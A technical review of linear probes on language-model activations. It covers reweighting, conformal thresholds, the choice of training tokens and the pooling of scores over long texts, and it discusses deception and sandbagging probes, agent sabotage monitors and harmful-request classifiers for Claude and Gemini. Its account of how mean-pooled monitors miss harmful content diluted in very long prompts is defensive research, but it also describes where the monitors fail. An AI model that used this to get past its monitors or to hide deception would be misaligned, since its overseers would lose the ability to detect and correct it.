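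Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how weighting training examples affects neural networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images classified as dogs no longer clearly depended on them. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point.

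The L2 penalty on large weights, which many probes already use, restored some of the effect of reweighting by stopping the margins from growing. Stopping training early also restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. With an L2 penalty, the strength of the correction depends on the strength of the penalty, which people usually choose for other reasons. Removing examples from one class had a clear effect even without a penalty, and Byrd and Lipton suggest this as an alternative when the training set is large enough.

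Their experiments weighted examples by class, not by density ratio, and mostly used deep networks. But the theory that motivated them concerns linear classifiers, and their unpenalised logistic regression on two-dimensional data also ended up near the widest-gap solution. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of the effect. A useful check is therefore to fit the probe with and without weights and measure the angle between the two directions, since an angle close to zero means the weighting had essentially no effect.

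A probe built from class means avoids this problem because it is not fitted to separate the training set. Replacing each class mean with a weighted mean changes w directly, however many coordinates there are. Under covariate shift and with correct weights, the weighted means estimate the class means at the reading position, but they are very noisy when the effective sample size is small.

### Fewer dimensions and bounded weights

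One partial remedy for poor overlap is to compute the weights from a few summary features instead of the full activation, since distributions that barely overlap in 4,096 dimensions may overlap well in six.

*Fisher Random Walk* (2025), which compares language models by their answers to questions, reweighted clinical-knowledge questions to match college-medicine questions. To do this, it reduced the question embeddings (vectors that represent each question's meaning) to six principal components, a number chosen by cross-validation. The weighted results closely matched those from the actual college-medicine questions, while the unweighted results differed noticeably. The shift between the two sets was moderate, since both are about medicine.

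For probes, the projection should keep the directions that predict the label and drop those that only encode position. In the example with a drift of 50, dropping the second coordinate would make all the weights equal to 1, which is correct. However, reweighting then relies on a different assumption, that the label probabilities match at both positions for each value of the projection. Averaging over the dropped directions can make this false even if the probabilities match for each full activation, just as it can for the probe's score.

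The other remedy is to use a ratio that can't grow without limit. *Fisher Random Walk* also used the relative density ratio, which compares the reading position with a mixture of the two positions:

φ(h) = p_read(h) / [α·p_read(h) + (1 − α)·p_train(h)] = r(h) / (α·r(h) + 1 − α)

It can't exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1, a weight of 1 stays at 1, a weight of 100 becomes 9.2, and no weight can be larger than 10. Used directly, φ acts as a gentler form of clipping and has the same drawback of aiming at a slightly different distribution. Liu and colleagues instead estimate φ because it is smoother and easier to learn, cap the estimate, and convert it back:

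r(h) = (1 − α)·φ(h) / (1 − α·φ(h))

They prove that this works well for regression if unlabelled examples far outnumber labelled ones, which is realistic for activations. But it can't create overlap, because φ is zero wherever r is zero.

### Weighting a threshold instead of a probe

Weights can also correct a threshold without changing the model. Conformal prediction sets a threshold using the error scores of labelled calibration cases. It guarantees that, for example, at least 90% of new cases will score below the threshold, provided they come from the same distribution as the calibration cases.

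Weighted conformal prediction, introduced in 2019, extends this to covariate shift. Each calibration score counts for a share

r_i / (r_1 + … + r_n + r_new)

and the remaining share, r_new divided by the same sum, is placed at infinity to allow for the new case. The threshold is the 90th percentile of this weighted distribution.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested it on a frozen model that predicts what a robot arm's camera will see next. The model made larger errors on larger movements, so they shifted the test data towards large movements and checked how often the errors stayed below a threshold meant to cover 90% of cases. A logistic classifier supplied the weights:

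| Shift | No weights | Learned weights | Learned weights, clipped at 5 | Effective size of 500 calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| Mild | 81.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| Moderate | 69.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| Strong | 55.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

Under the strongest shift, learned weights brought coverage back from 55% to about 91%. The effective sample size in the last column is for unclipped weights. Clipping raised it from 73 to 125 but lowered coverage by seven percentage points, because the large weights were accurate. Mittal and Gupta prove that coverage can fall below the target by at most the total variation distance between the true new distribution and the one the weights imply. This distance is the largest difference in the probability the two distributions assign to any event, and it was 0.9 percentage points for the learned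 weights and 18.7 for the clipped ones.

This was close to a best case for weighting because the shift acted on one known feature, every movement in the test data also occurred in the calibration data, and the classifier had exactly the right form. The result is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it provides little evidence about whether they hold for activations at two token positions.

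In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) consider it infeasible to estimate density ratios directly from text, so they computed weights from 384-dimensional embeddings of the questions. They calibrated 16 language models on one subject of a multiple-choice benchmark and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Each model returned a set of answers meant to contain the correct one 90% of the time. Without weights, median coverage was below 90% for several models. Weighting raised the median for every model but also made the answer sets somewhat larger.

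Part of that gain may come from extra caution rather than better weights. To keep the threshold stable, Lin and colleagues replace r_new with the largest calibration weight. This puts between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1) of the total weight at infinity, where n_eff is the effective sample size. With n_eff = 100, that is between 1% and 9%, enough to enlarge the sets noticeably whatever the weights are. They reply that coverage improved most where the unweighted method fell furthest short and barely changed where it was already adequate. This suggests that the correction responds to the shift, though a smaller effective sample size on the pairs that improved most would also produce more caution there.

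For an alarm, large weights create a further problem. Hennhöfer and Preisach studied alarms that fire when a new case has a small p-value, which here is the weighted share of calibration cases that score at least as high. The new case counts towards its own p-value, so this can't go below

r_new / (r_1 + … + r_n + r_new)

If the calibration weights sum to 100 and the new case has a weight of 20, its p-value is at least 0.17, so an alarm set to fire below 0.01 cannot fire, however extreme the score is. The standard fix adds random noise, which would let this alarm fire on the most extreme scores only about 6% of the time. Hennhöfer and Preisach instead smooth the calibration scores into a continuous curve. This restored detections in their tests but gives up the exact guarantee for finite samples. In a sweep, the alarm would be weakest on the activations least like the training data, because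 those would have the largest weights.

Often an alarm needs no weights at all, because enough harmless texts can set its threshold directly at the reading position.

### Probes at different token positions

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that reweights a probe's training activations to match another token position. The case for trying it rests on theory and on results from other kinds of data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested probes under covariate shift in the prompts, such as a change of language or altered names. Ordinary logistic regression generalized better than probes built on sparse autoencoder features. Both kinds of probe were trained without reweighting, so the result does not show whether reweighting would have improved either.

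Researchers may have had little reason to try reweighting. If a label describes a whole text, it applies at every position, so they can refit the probe at the reading position with the labels they already have. Refitting is simpler than reweighting and doesn't assume covariate shift. Reweighting makes more sense when the labels describe individual tokens and exist at only one position.

Even then, a few new labels can provide more information than a large reweighted set. In the Gaussian example with D = 2, where a classifier can tell the positions apart 84% of the time, 10,000 labelled activations from the training position provide about as much information as 180 from the reading position. Labelling 200 tokens at the reading position would provide at least as much, and would also show whether the same activation corresponds to a different label there.

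## Choosing and labelling the tokens to train on

Recalibration and reweighting try to rescue a probe whose training tokens differ from the tokens it reads. The alternative is to retrain it on tokens like the ones it will read. This means deciding which tokens of each text go into the training set and what label each one gets. Four designs cover most of the options:

| Training tokens | What the score estimates | Labels needed | Where a sweep makes sense |
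|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen token per text | the text's label, from that kind of token | one per text | the same kind of token; anywhere else needs a test |
| Every token, with the text's label | how often texts with such an activation are positive | one per text | positions covered in training, as a forecast |
| Every token, with its own label | whether this token or phrase is positive | one per token or phrase | positions covered in training, as a local detector |
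| One random token per text | either of the two above, depending on the label | one per text | as for the matching design above |

The label determines what the score means because log loss is lowest when the score equals the share of positive labels among training tokens with that activation. In the invented restaurant review, a probe trained with the review's label on every token should estimate, at "cold", the probability that the whole review is positive, while a probe trained on word labels should give "cold" a low score.

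Drawing one random token per text mainly saves storage. If each token's activation is 4,096 two-byte numbers, storing every token of 10,000 texts of 500 tokens takes 41 GB, while storing one token per text takes 82 MB. This loses less information than that ratio suggests, because neighbouring tokens carry much of the same information. Random draws also give every text the same influence, whereas using every token gives a 1,000-token text ten times the influence of a 100-token one. The drawback is that, with local labels, random draws yield few positives when positives are rare. If 5% of the tokens in deceptive answers are deceptive, 1,000 random draws from such answers yield only about 50 deceptive tokens.

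### Picking a single token

A small change in which token is read can affect a probe's accuracy. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to tell whether a piece of text favoured short-term or long-term outcomes. Each prompt contained a question and one choice. The probes first read the last token of the prompt, which is always the newline that the chat template puts after the word "assistant". Moving to the last token of the choice raised accuracy at the best layer from about 93% to 99.2%.

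The test set held about 120 prompts, so the gain is roughly seven prompts. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also report that the length of the steering vector they derived from the activations grew from 2.62 to 30.30, and they call the earlier vector essentially noise. That seems too harsh. The earlier 93% accuracy is far above the 50% expected from guessing, so the newline evidently carried a lot of information about the choice, though less than the choice's last word. Vector lengths at two kinds of token are also hard to compare, because the activations can differ greatly in size.

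The best token also depends on the label. In another part of the study, the model chose between two options itself. In two-dimensional plots of the activations, short-term and long-term preferences overlapped at the marker that closes the user's message but were cleanly separated three tokens later, at the word "assistant". A probe might have separated them at an earlier token than the plots did. Still, the pattern is plausible, because the meaning of a written choice is available at its last word, while the model's own decision may take a few more tokens to form.

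For labels that describe a whole text, using a single late token can work nearly as well as using every token. *Monkey Jump* found a gap of only 1 to 3 percentage points between its best single position and pooling over the text.

In long answers, the important token can be in the middle. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) introduced probing at the exact answer tokens, the words on which an answer's correctness depends. If someone asks for the capital of South Carolina and the model replies "It is Columbia, a hub for government, culture, and education", the exact answer is "Columbia". *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier paper found a stronger signal of factual errors there than at any other token tested. However, such a probe is awkward to run across every token in a text. It was trained only on exact answers, so its scores on other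 words are extrapolations, and using it as intended requires locating the exact answer in every new text.

Luo and colleagues then asked where the signal at these tokens comes from. In 12 models, they stopped all later tokens from attending to the question's key words, and sorted the answers by whether the probe's prediction flipped, meaning that it had depended on the question. Sorting this way guaranteed that the two groups would differ somewhat, but they also differed when the model processed the answer without the question, which is better evidence of a real difference. When the prediction depended on the question, the answer was more often correct and tended to concern a better-known subject.

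A probe at one well-chosen token can therefore rely on two kinds of evidence, one from the question and one from the answer alone. Luo and colleagues used this distinction to build a detector with several specialised probes, and report that their methods improved AUROC by up to 10%.

### The noise in inherited labels

Suppose a deceptive answer has 100 tokens, of which 5 carry the deception. If every token inherits the answer's label, the other 95 are labelled deceptive even though they are neutral.

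Suppose also that neutral tokens look the same in both answers. Of the 195 neutral tokens, 95 have the label "deceptive", so the ideal score is 49% for a neutral token and 100% for each of the other 5 tokens. With unlimited data, a good enough probe would still rank the right tokens highest, but inherited labels cause three practical problems.

Inherited labels can make a good detector look bad. If 100 tokens inherit a "deceptive" label but only 5 are deceptive, a detector that found exactly those 5 would have an AUROC of only 0.525 against the inherited labels, because the other 95 "positives" would tie with the negatives. Its accuracy would also be 52.5% if the set had equal numbers of positives and negatives. A developer who tuned the probe on these numbers might discard the best version.

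Inherited labels also weaken the signal. If deceptive tokens differ from neutral ones by a vector Δ, then

difference of class means = 5% × Δ + 95% × 0 = 0.05 Δ

The vector points in the right direction but is 20 times shorter. Averaging over more tokens partly makes up for this. If the tokens were independent, inherited labels would require about 39 times as many answers as correct token labels to estimate the direction equally well.

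The most serious problem is that a difference spread across the whole answer can outweigh the deception signal. If the deceptive answers are slightly more formal, and this moves every token by a tenth of Δ in some other direction, the class means differ twice as much in formality as in deception, so the probe learns mostly formality.

This assumes that neutral tokens look the same in both answers. If the activations already encode a plan to deceive before the first word, they may encode it at every token, and the inherited labels may all be correct. The amount of label noise therefore depends on the property being probed. It is severe for a false date in a long biography but may be mild for the stakes of a conversation. In the harmful responses discussed earlier, about a third of the words counted as harmful, so the difference of means would shrink to a third of its full size instead of a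 twentieth.

### Giving tokens their own labels

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) reports the most thorough test of token labels. The aim was a probe that flags invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. The probe targets entities rather than whole claims because an entity occupies a definite stretch of tokens, while a claim is often clear only once the sentence is finished.

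Several models wrote long, detailed answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet then found the entities in them and checked each one by web search. Each token in an entity got that entity's label, and tokens outside entities were labelled negative. The main training set had about 25,000 responses.

Even these labels are too coarse for some tokens. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. The training loss therefore combines two terms:

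loss = (1 − ω) × [weighted log loss over all tokens] + ω × [log loss of each entity's highest token score]

The value of ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first, every token in an invented entity should score high. By the end, only one of its tokens needs to, while all tokens in a genuine entity must still score low.

Tokens inside entities get ten times the weight of other tokens, because otherwise the probe could do well just by learning what an entity looks like. Suppose a text has 900 ordinary tokens, 70 in genuine entities and 30 in invented ones. The weighting raises genuine entities' share of the total weight on negative examples from 7% to 44%, so the training loss penalizes confusing genuine and invented entities much more heavily.

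These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with the best of three measures of the model's uncertainty. The last column gives the share of positives caught at a 10% false-alarm rate.

| Test data | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | Caught by linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 65% |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.87 | 65% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.95 | 86% |
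| Mathematics solutions | 0.79 | 0.86 | 69% |

The probe wasn't trained on the medical or mathematics data, so its advantage isn't confined to the kinds of prompts it was trained on. Adding small trainable adapters to the model's layers raised AUROC on long factual answers to 0.90, but the adapters change the activations, so the probe no longer reads those of the original model.

The results for long answers cover only tokens inside entities that the annotator had already found. They show that the probe can separate invented entities from genuine ones, but not how often it raises false alarms on the words between entities. In a test closer to real use, Obeso and colleagues stopped the model whenever any token's score crossed a threshold. They found that reducing hallucinations by a meaningful amount also meant losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical.

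The labels are also noisy. A human agreed with the annotator on 84% of 50 entities. When the team planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the annotator caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. A detector that classified every entity correctly could reach an AUROC of only about 0.82 against labels with those error rates, provided its scores were unrelated to the annotator's mistakes. The probes scored higher, so either the labels are more accurate on the models' own writing than on the planted errors, or the probes have learned some of the annotator's mistakes.

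Token labels are much easier to collect for short answers, since each trivia answer has just one entity to check. But linear probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, however many short examples they had. On short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones. Long and short answers differ in content as well as length, so position isn't the only possible cause of these gaps. Whatever the cause, if a probe will be used on long texts, it makes sense to include long texts in training, even though they take more work to label.

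*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the token labels used in earlier work but replaces the linear probe with small neural networks. It argues that linear probes miss nonlinear patterns, and reports better token-level detection with the neural networks.

A small informal experiment compared several of the designs on a model with half a billion parameters. The training texts were questions with short answers, some containing a false statement. Claude 3.5 Haiku marked the false words in about 100 of these texts. A probe trained on these marks gave high scores to the false words in new answers and to little else. Probes trained on last tokens or on average activations could classify whole answers, but their scores were spread over many irrelevant words. A probe trained on all tokens with inherited labels did badly even at classification, as the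 example of the 100-token answer suggests.

The experiment's author chose the probes' settings using the test data and lightly cherry-picked the examples shown. A model other than the one probed wrote the texts, false words made of several tokens caused problems, and a quick trial on statements in another format mostly failed. The result shows that a precise token-level probe is possible on a narrow dataset, but not that one would work in general.

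A token label also has to go on the word that determines whether the sentence is true. In "An insect has two legs", labelling "two" as the false word would require the probe to separate identical activations, because the activation at "two" is the same in the true sentence "An insect has two antennae".

### Which tokens deception probes use

Researchers usually train deception probes on inherited labels and arrange the training data so that those labels are reasonable. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) established this approach in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They place the same true statement after two system prompts, one asking for honesty and the other for deception, and train the probe to tell which prompt came before it. Because the statement is identical, the probe can only use the prompt's effect on the activations.

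The probe trains on all the response tokens except the last five. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains this choice with the sentence "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The activations before "largest" are compatible with a true or a false ending, so training on them pushes the probe towards detecting the intention to deceive instead of the truth of the sentence. To score a new response, the method averages the probe's scores over the response's tokens.

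Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that their probe reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 in tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations. The probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. A probe trained on the openings of short facts can therefore work on different kinds of text, at least when it scores whole responses. These figures don't show whether the highest-scoring token is the deceptive one.

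Natarajan and colleagues measured how much the choice of tokens matters compared with other choices. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different prompt pairs, facts, layers and token rules, repeated the exercise on Llama-3.3-70B, and split the variation in AUROC among these factors:

| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
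| Facts used in training | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The square roots of these shares measure typical effects on AUROC. On Gemma, changing the prompt pair typically changed AUROC about 11 times as much as changing the token rule did. The five rules were the first 5 tokens, the first 10, all but the last 5, all but the last 10, and only the chat-template tokens.

This is good evidence that someone building a deception probe of this kind should spend more time on the prompts than on the tokens, but weak evidence about token choice in general. A factor's share depends on how much its options differ, and the prompts differed a lot, with some written for non-deceptive behaviour. None of the token rules used separate labels for individual tokens. The comparison also judged whole responses, where a probe may be able to detect a shared intention at almost any token, while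 a heat map needs much finer information.

The match between training data and test data mattered far more. On one set of lies about known facts, the probe with the standard prompts had an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing. The best prompt pair for that set raised it to 0.697. Probes trained on part of each test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets, although those scores could partly reflect quirks of the datasets.

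Bajwa and Poesio train on the tokens where the behaviour occurs. In one of their deception examples, they keep only 7 of the 56 tokens, because the system prompt reveals the label. In the sycophancy data, they leave out the user's turn, which also prevents the probe from succeeding just by detecting whether the user's claim is true. In the high-stakes data, they also drop the chat-template tokens, which made up 53% of a training example and diluted the average. Rios-Sialer and colleagues' newline result shows that template tokens can carry information, so the choice to drop them should be tested.

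Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid much of the position problem by creating the same kind of token wherever they need a score. At the point they want to check, they insert a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and supply the answers "Yes." and "No." in turn. They apply linear probes to the last token before each answer's end-of-turn marker and use the difference between the two answers' scores as the final score. Anything that raises both scores equally, including an offset caused by position, cancels out.

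The training set contained about 153,000 conversations, and the method was used to monitor agents after every tool call. The strongest probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one sabotage benchmark, but that probe is a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens, so the figure doesn't apply to linear probes. The method scores each step instead of each word, and every check requires the model to process extra tokens.

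### Keeping a probe from learning position

Training on many positions lets a probe learn to ignore position. But if the share of positive labels changes along the text, the probe can learn to predict the label partly from the position information in the activations.

Inherited labels create this problem whenever one class has longer texts. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of honest answers of 200 tokens and deceptive answers of 400. Every token after the 200th then has the deceptive label, and ranking tokens by index alone gives an AUROC of 0.75. Hollinsworth and colleagues guard against this by balancing their dataset exactly by label and controlling for length and number of messages. In Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' pairs, the same words follow both prompts, so neither response length nor wording can predict the label.

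Local labels can have the same problem even when all texts are equally long. To label the sentences of a model's reasoning, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and forces an immediate answer. Each label records whether the model has no confident answer yet, a temporary one, or its final one. This takes a lot of computation, since 100 sentences need 101 forced answers. Nearly all the reasoning traces start without an answer, and most end with a long stretch after the final answer is fixed. If the switch to the final answer came at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through, a rule that labels sentences "final" only in the second half would be right 90% of the time.

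High accuracy on such labels is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found the model's commitment to an answer. The study's better test is whether the probe fires close to the actual switch. For gpt-oss-20b on three datasets not used in training, the probe fired within two sentences after the switch in 69–97% of traces. The switch point varies between traces, so a probe that tracked only position could not easily do this.

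Balancing the labels at each position removes the shortcut. Suppose the training set has 1,000 early tokens, 100 of them positive, and 1,000 late tokens, 900 of them positive. Position alone then gives an AUROC of 0.90. One remedy is to keep 100 positives and 100 negatives from each position and discard the rest, which leaves 400 tokens. Another is to keep everything and weight each token:

weight = (tokens at that position) / (2 × tokens at that position with the same label)

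| Position | Weight of a positive | Weight of a negative |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 | 0.56 |
| Late | 0.56 | 5 |

Positives and negatives now have equal total weight at each position, so position alone gives an AUROC of 0.5. The effective sample size is 720 tokens, more than the 400 left after discarding tokens. In long texts, positions can go into bins, such as tokens 1–50 and 51–200. A bin with no positives can't be balanced, and a probe's scores there remain untested.

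Balancing by index may not be enough, because the distance from the end, the length of the text and the type of token can also be related to the label. A classifier trained only on these features shows how much of the probe's AUROC they could explain. The probe's AUROC within each bin is a more direct check, because a probe that had learned only the bins would score 0.5 in each.

Balancing also trains the probe as if half of the tokens at every position were positive, so its outputs need the base-rate correction for each position before anyone reads them as probabilities. If late tokens really are positive more often, the correction restores that information as an explicit number that someone can check and update when texts get longer.

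## Combining token scores over a long sequence

Most uses of a probe need one score per text, even when the probe runs on every token. A pooling rule combines the token scores into that single score, and the choice of rule can determine whether a probe works on long texts. The table gives the main rules, where s_t = w·h_t + b is the score at token t and T is the number of tokens.

| Pooling rule | Score for the whole text |
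|---|---|
| Mean | (s_1 + … + s_T) / T |
| Last token | s_T |
| Maximum | the highest s_t |
| Exponential moving average (EMA) | the highest m_t, where m_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·m_(t−1) and m_0 = 0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | the highest average of s over any k consecutive tokens |
| Attention | a_1·(v·h_1) + … + a_T·(v·h_T), where a_t = exp(q·h_t) / [exp(q·h_1) + … + exp(q·h_T)] |

For a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation, so developers can train on one vector per text. The results can differ if they convert the scores to probabilities before averaging. For example, two tokens that score −1 and 5 have an average score of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but their separate probabilities (0.27 and 0.99) average 0.63.

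An EMA with α = 0.5 puts 94% of its weight on the latest four tokens and reduces noise only as much as a plain average of three tokens would. Attention pooling learns a vector v that determines each token's score and a vector q that determines how much that score counts.

### Dilution and accumulated false alarms

Suppose a harmful passage raises the scores of 50 tokens by 10 each. The mean score rises by 1 in a 500-token prompt, but by only 10 × 50 / 100,000 = 0.005 in a 100,000-token prompt. If the mean scores of harmless prompts typically differ by 0.1 because of their subject or style, a rise of 0.005 is too small to detect.

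The maximum has the opposite problem. If each harmless token has a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, and tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in T tokens is

1 − 0.999^T

If a text is flagged whenever any one of its tokens scores above a threshold, longer texts are more likely to be flagged by mistake. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token and independent errors, the chance of wrongly flagging a text is about 10% for 100 tokens, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.9% for 10,000. Keeping that chance at 5% for a 1,000-token text would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 20,000 per token.

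Correlation between neighbouring tokens can reduce the chance of a false alarm in a long sequence. If false flags come in runs of ten, a rate of 0.1% per token means one run per 10,000 tokens, and the chance of a false alarm in 1,000 tokens is about 10%, compared with 63% if tokens were independent. But correlation also makes averaging less effective. The average of ten independent scores has 0.32 times the spread of a single score, but this rises to 0.74 times if every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5. Requiring several flags in a row also becomes less effective. Three independent false flags at 0.1% each would coincide once in a billion positions, but if each false flag has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the false alarm rate only drops from 0.1% to 0.08%.

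Averaging over a short window and then taking the highest window is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. Suppose every token's score has a spread of 1, tokens are independent, and positive texts contain a run of 50 tokens that score 2 higher on average. AUROC for texts of equal length is then roughly:

| Tokens per text | Mean | Maximum | Maximum of 10-token rolling means |
|---|---|---|---|
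| 500 | 0.999 | 0.98 | nearly 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.59 | 0.64 | nearly 1 |

The rolling mean works so well partly because the window fits inside the run. With a 5-token signal and a 40-token window, the average would rise by only 0.25, so the signal would again be diluted, on a smaller scale.

A probe that ranks texts perfectly at each length may still have no single threshold that works at every length. If a threshold flags 1% of harmless 500-token texts, and each additional 500 tokens adds an independent chance of a false flag, the same threshold will flag about 87% of harmless 100,000-token texts. This applies to rolling means as much as to the plain maximum.

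### Where in the text the evidence is

On texts of ordinary length, no pooling rule is best in every case. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules for detecting high-stakes conversations of up to about 4,000 tokens. Attention, the mean and a softmax rule that gives higher-scoring tokens more weight did best, while using only the last token consistently did poorly. They suggest that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation. The two rules based on a maximum did nearly as well as the best rules on one medical dataset, perhaps because single words there reveal the stakes.

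Bajwa and Poesio found that the ranking of their probes depended on the behaviour being detected. On new high-stakes conversations, their three probes that used every token had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, and their two last-token probes had 0.69. For sycophancy, a last-token probe was best at 0.88 and the mean-pooled probes came last. The sycophantic and candid replies followed the same template and usually differed in the final content word, so averaging diluted the one informative word with the shared ones. Learned attention pooling was still competitive for sycophancy, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the answer token.

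EleutherAI, a research group, also found that the mean did better than the last token on one collection of datasets and worse on another. Its attention probes add a learned bias to each token's attention, proportional to the token's position, which could cause problems on long texts. If the bias grows by 0.01 per token, a token 500 places before the end gets less than 1% of the last token's weight, other things being equal. This mildly favors later tokens in a 200-token training text, but in a 100,000-token text the probe's output would depend almost entirely on the last few hundred tokens.

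Max pooling seems to work best for detecting errors in long factual answers. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), it had the highest average AUROC in all six combinations of model and answer length, and every pooling rule beat the probes that read one fixed position. For one model, max pooling's lead over mean pooling grew from 8.1 percentage points with a 256-token limit to 12.1 with a 1,024-token limit. This is consistent with longer answers diluting the mean, but the prompts and the share of wrong answers also changed, so length may not be the whole explanation.

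### Training with one rule and testing with another

McKenzie and colleagues trained each probe through the same pooling rule they used to test it, so the loss penalised the kind of mistake that the test counted. This matters because an error on one token can barely change the pooled score under one rule and greatly change it under another. For example, if one token in a harmless 1,000-token text scores 20 and the rest score −2, the mean is about −1.98, so training through the mean barely penalises the high-scoring token. Taking the maximum at test time would instead give the text a score of 20, a confident false positive.

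In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately used different rules for combining tokens in training and testing. They trained linear probes on the mean activations of about 70,000 prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. One version also used the mean in testing. The other converted each token's score into a probability and took the highest exponential moving average (EMA), with α = 0.5. They chose the moving average because dangerous content can be a tiny part of a long prompt.

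The EMA version performed about as well as separate language-model classifiers that use 2–9% of the main model's compute, whereas the version that kept the mean did worse than the smallest classifier tested. So matching the rules isn't always best, because avoiding dilution can help more than the mismatch hurts. Applying the EMA to probabilities also limits the effect of a single extreme activation. One token can then add at most 0.5, while an outlier of 100 would add 50 if the EMA were applied to raw scores.

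They also tried appending a question about whether the prompt was harmful and reading the probe at the end of that question. The probe then always reads the same kind of token, and the model's attention combines the evidence. This did about as well as the EMA, but the added tokens raised the estimated extra compute from 0.1% to 3% of the main model's.

A later Anthropic design moves the training closer to the way the probe is used. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, average the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training, and then weight the loss at each position:

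loss for a text = sum over t of w_t × (log loss at t), with w_t proportional to exp(z_t/τ)

Here z_t is the windowed average, τ is a constant set to 1, and the weights add up to 1. The weighting addresses inherited labels. Suppose a harmful reply has 80 harmless positions with z = −3 followed by 20 harmful ones with z = 3. Each harmful position gets about 400 times the weight of a harmless one, so the harmless opening gets only 1% of the total weight and the probe can score it low with almost no penalty. In a harmless reply with one position at 3 and 99 at −3, the one high position gets 80% of the weight. Training therefore heavily penalises isolated high scores in harmless replies, which is appropriate when one flag is enough to stop a reply.

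The probes with both changes missed the fewest harmful exchanges at a fixed refusal rate on ordinary chats, and those with neither missed the most. In use, the team replaced the window with an exponential moving average (EMA) because an EMA needs to store only one number between tokens. They didn't try training with the EMA, so there is still a small mismatch between training and use.

### Gemini probes on prompts of 900,000 tokens

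The clearest evidence on length comes from Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyber attacks, using 3,175 examples, almost all of them short single prompts. For each probe design, they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on a set of validation prompts, none of which were long. They used the same validation prompts to set the threshold.

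The team built long test prompts by combining short requests with code from several public repositories. The ordinary prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The team built the harmful prompts in a similar way, placing the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

| Probe | Misses, short prompts | Misses, long prompts | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
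| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Linear, EMA | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The five probes perform similarly on short prompts. On long prompts, the mean misses nearly every attack. The EMA catches nearly all of them but also flags about one in seven ordinary prompts.

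Learned attention weights didn't prevent dilution, because they add up to 1 over the whole prompt. If each of 50 harmful tokens gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary token, together they get 94% of the total weight in a 500-token prompt but less than 1% in a 900,000-token prompt.

Rolling attention applies the attention weights within each 10-token window and takes the highest window score, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute the signal. This version first passes the activations through a small neural network and has ten sets of attention vectors, so it is not a linear probe, and its lead over the linear EMA can't be credited to the pooling rule alone. The linear probes may also be weaker than they need to be, since the same training set-up gave linear probes a median AUROC of 0.81 on public datasets, compared with 0.94 for logistic regression in earlier work.

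Training the attention probe on long prompts fixed the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations of long prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the software has to keep moving them in and out. A better pooling rule achieved similar error rates on long prompts without the extra cost.

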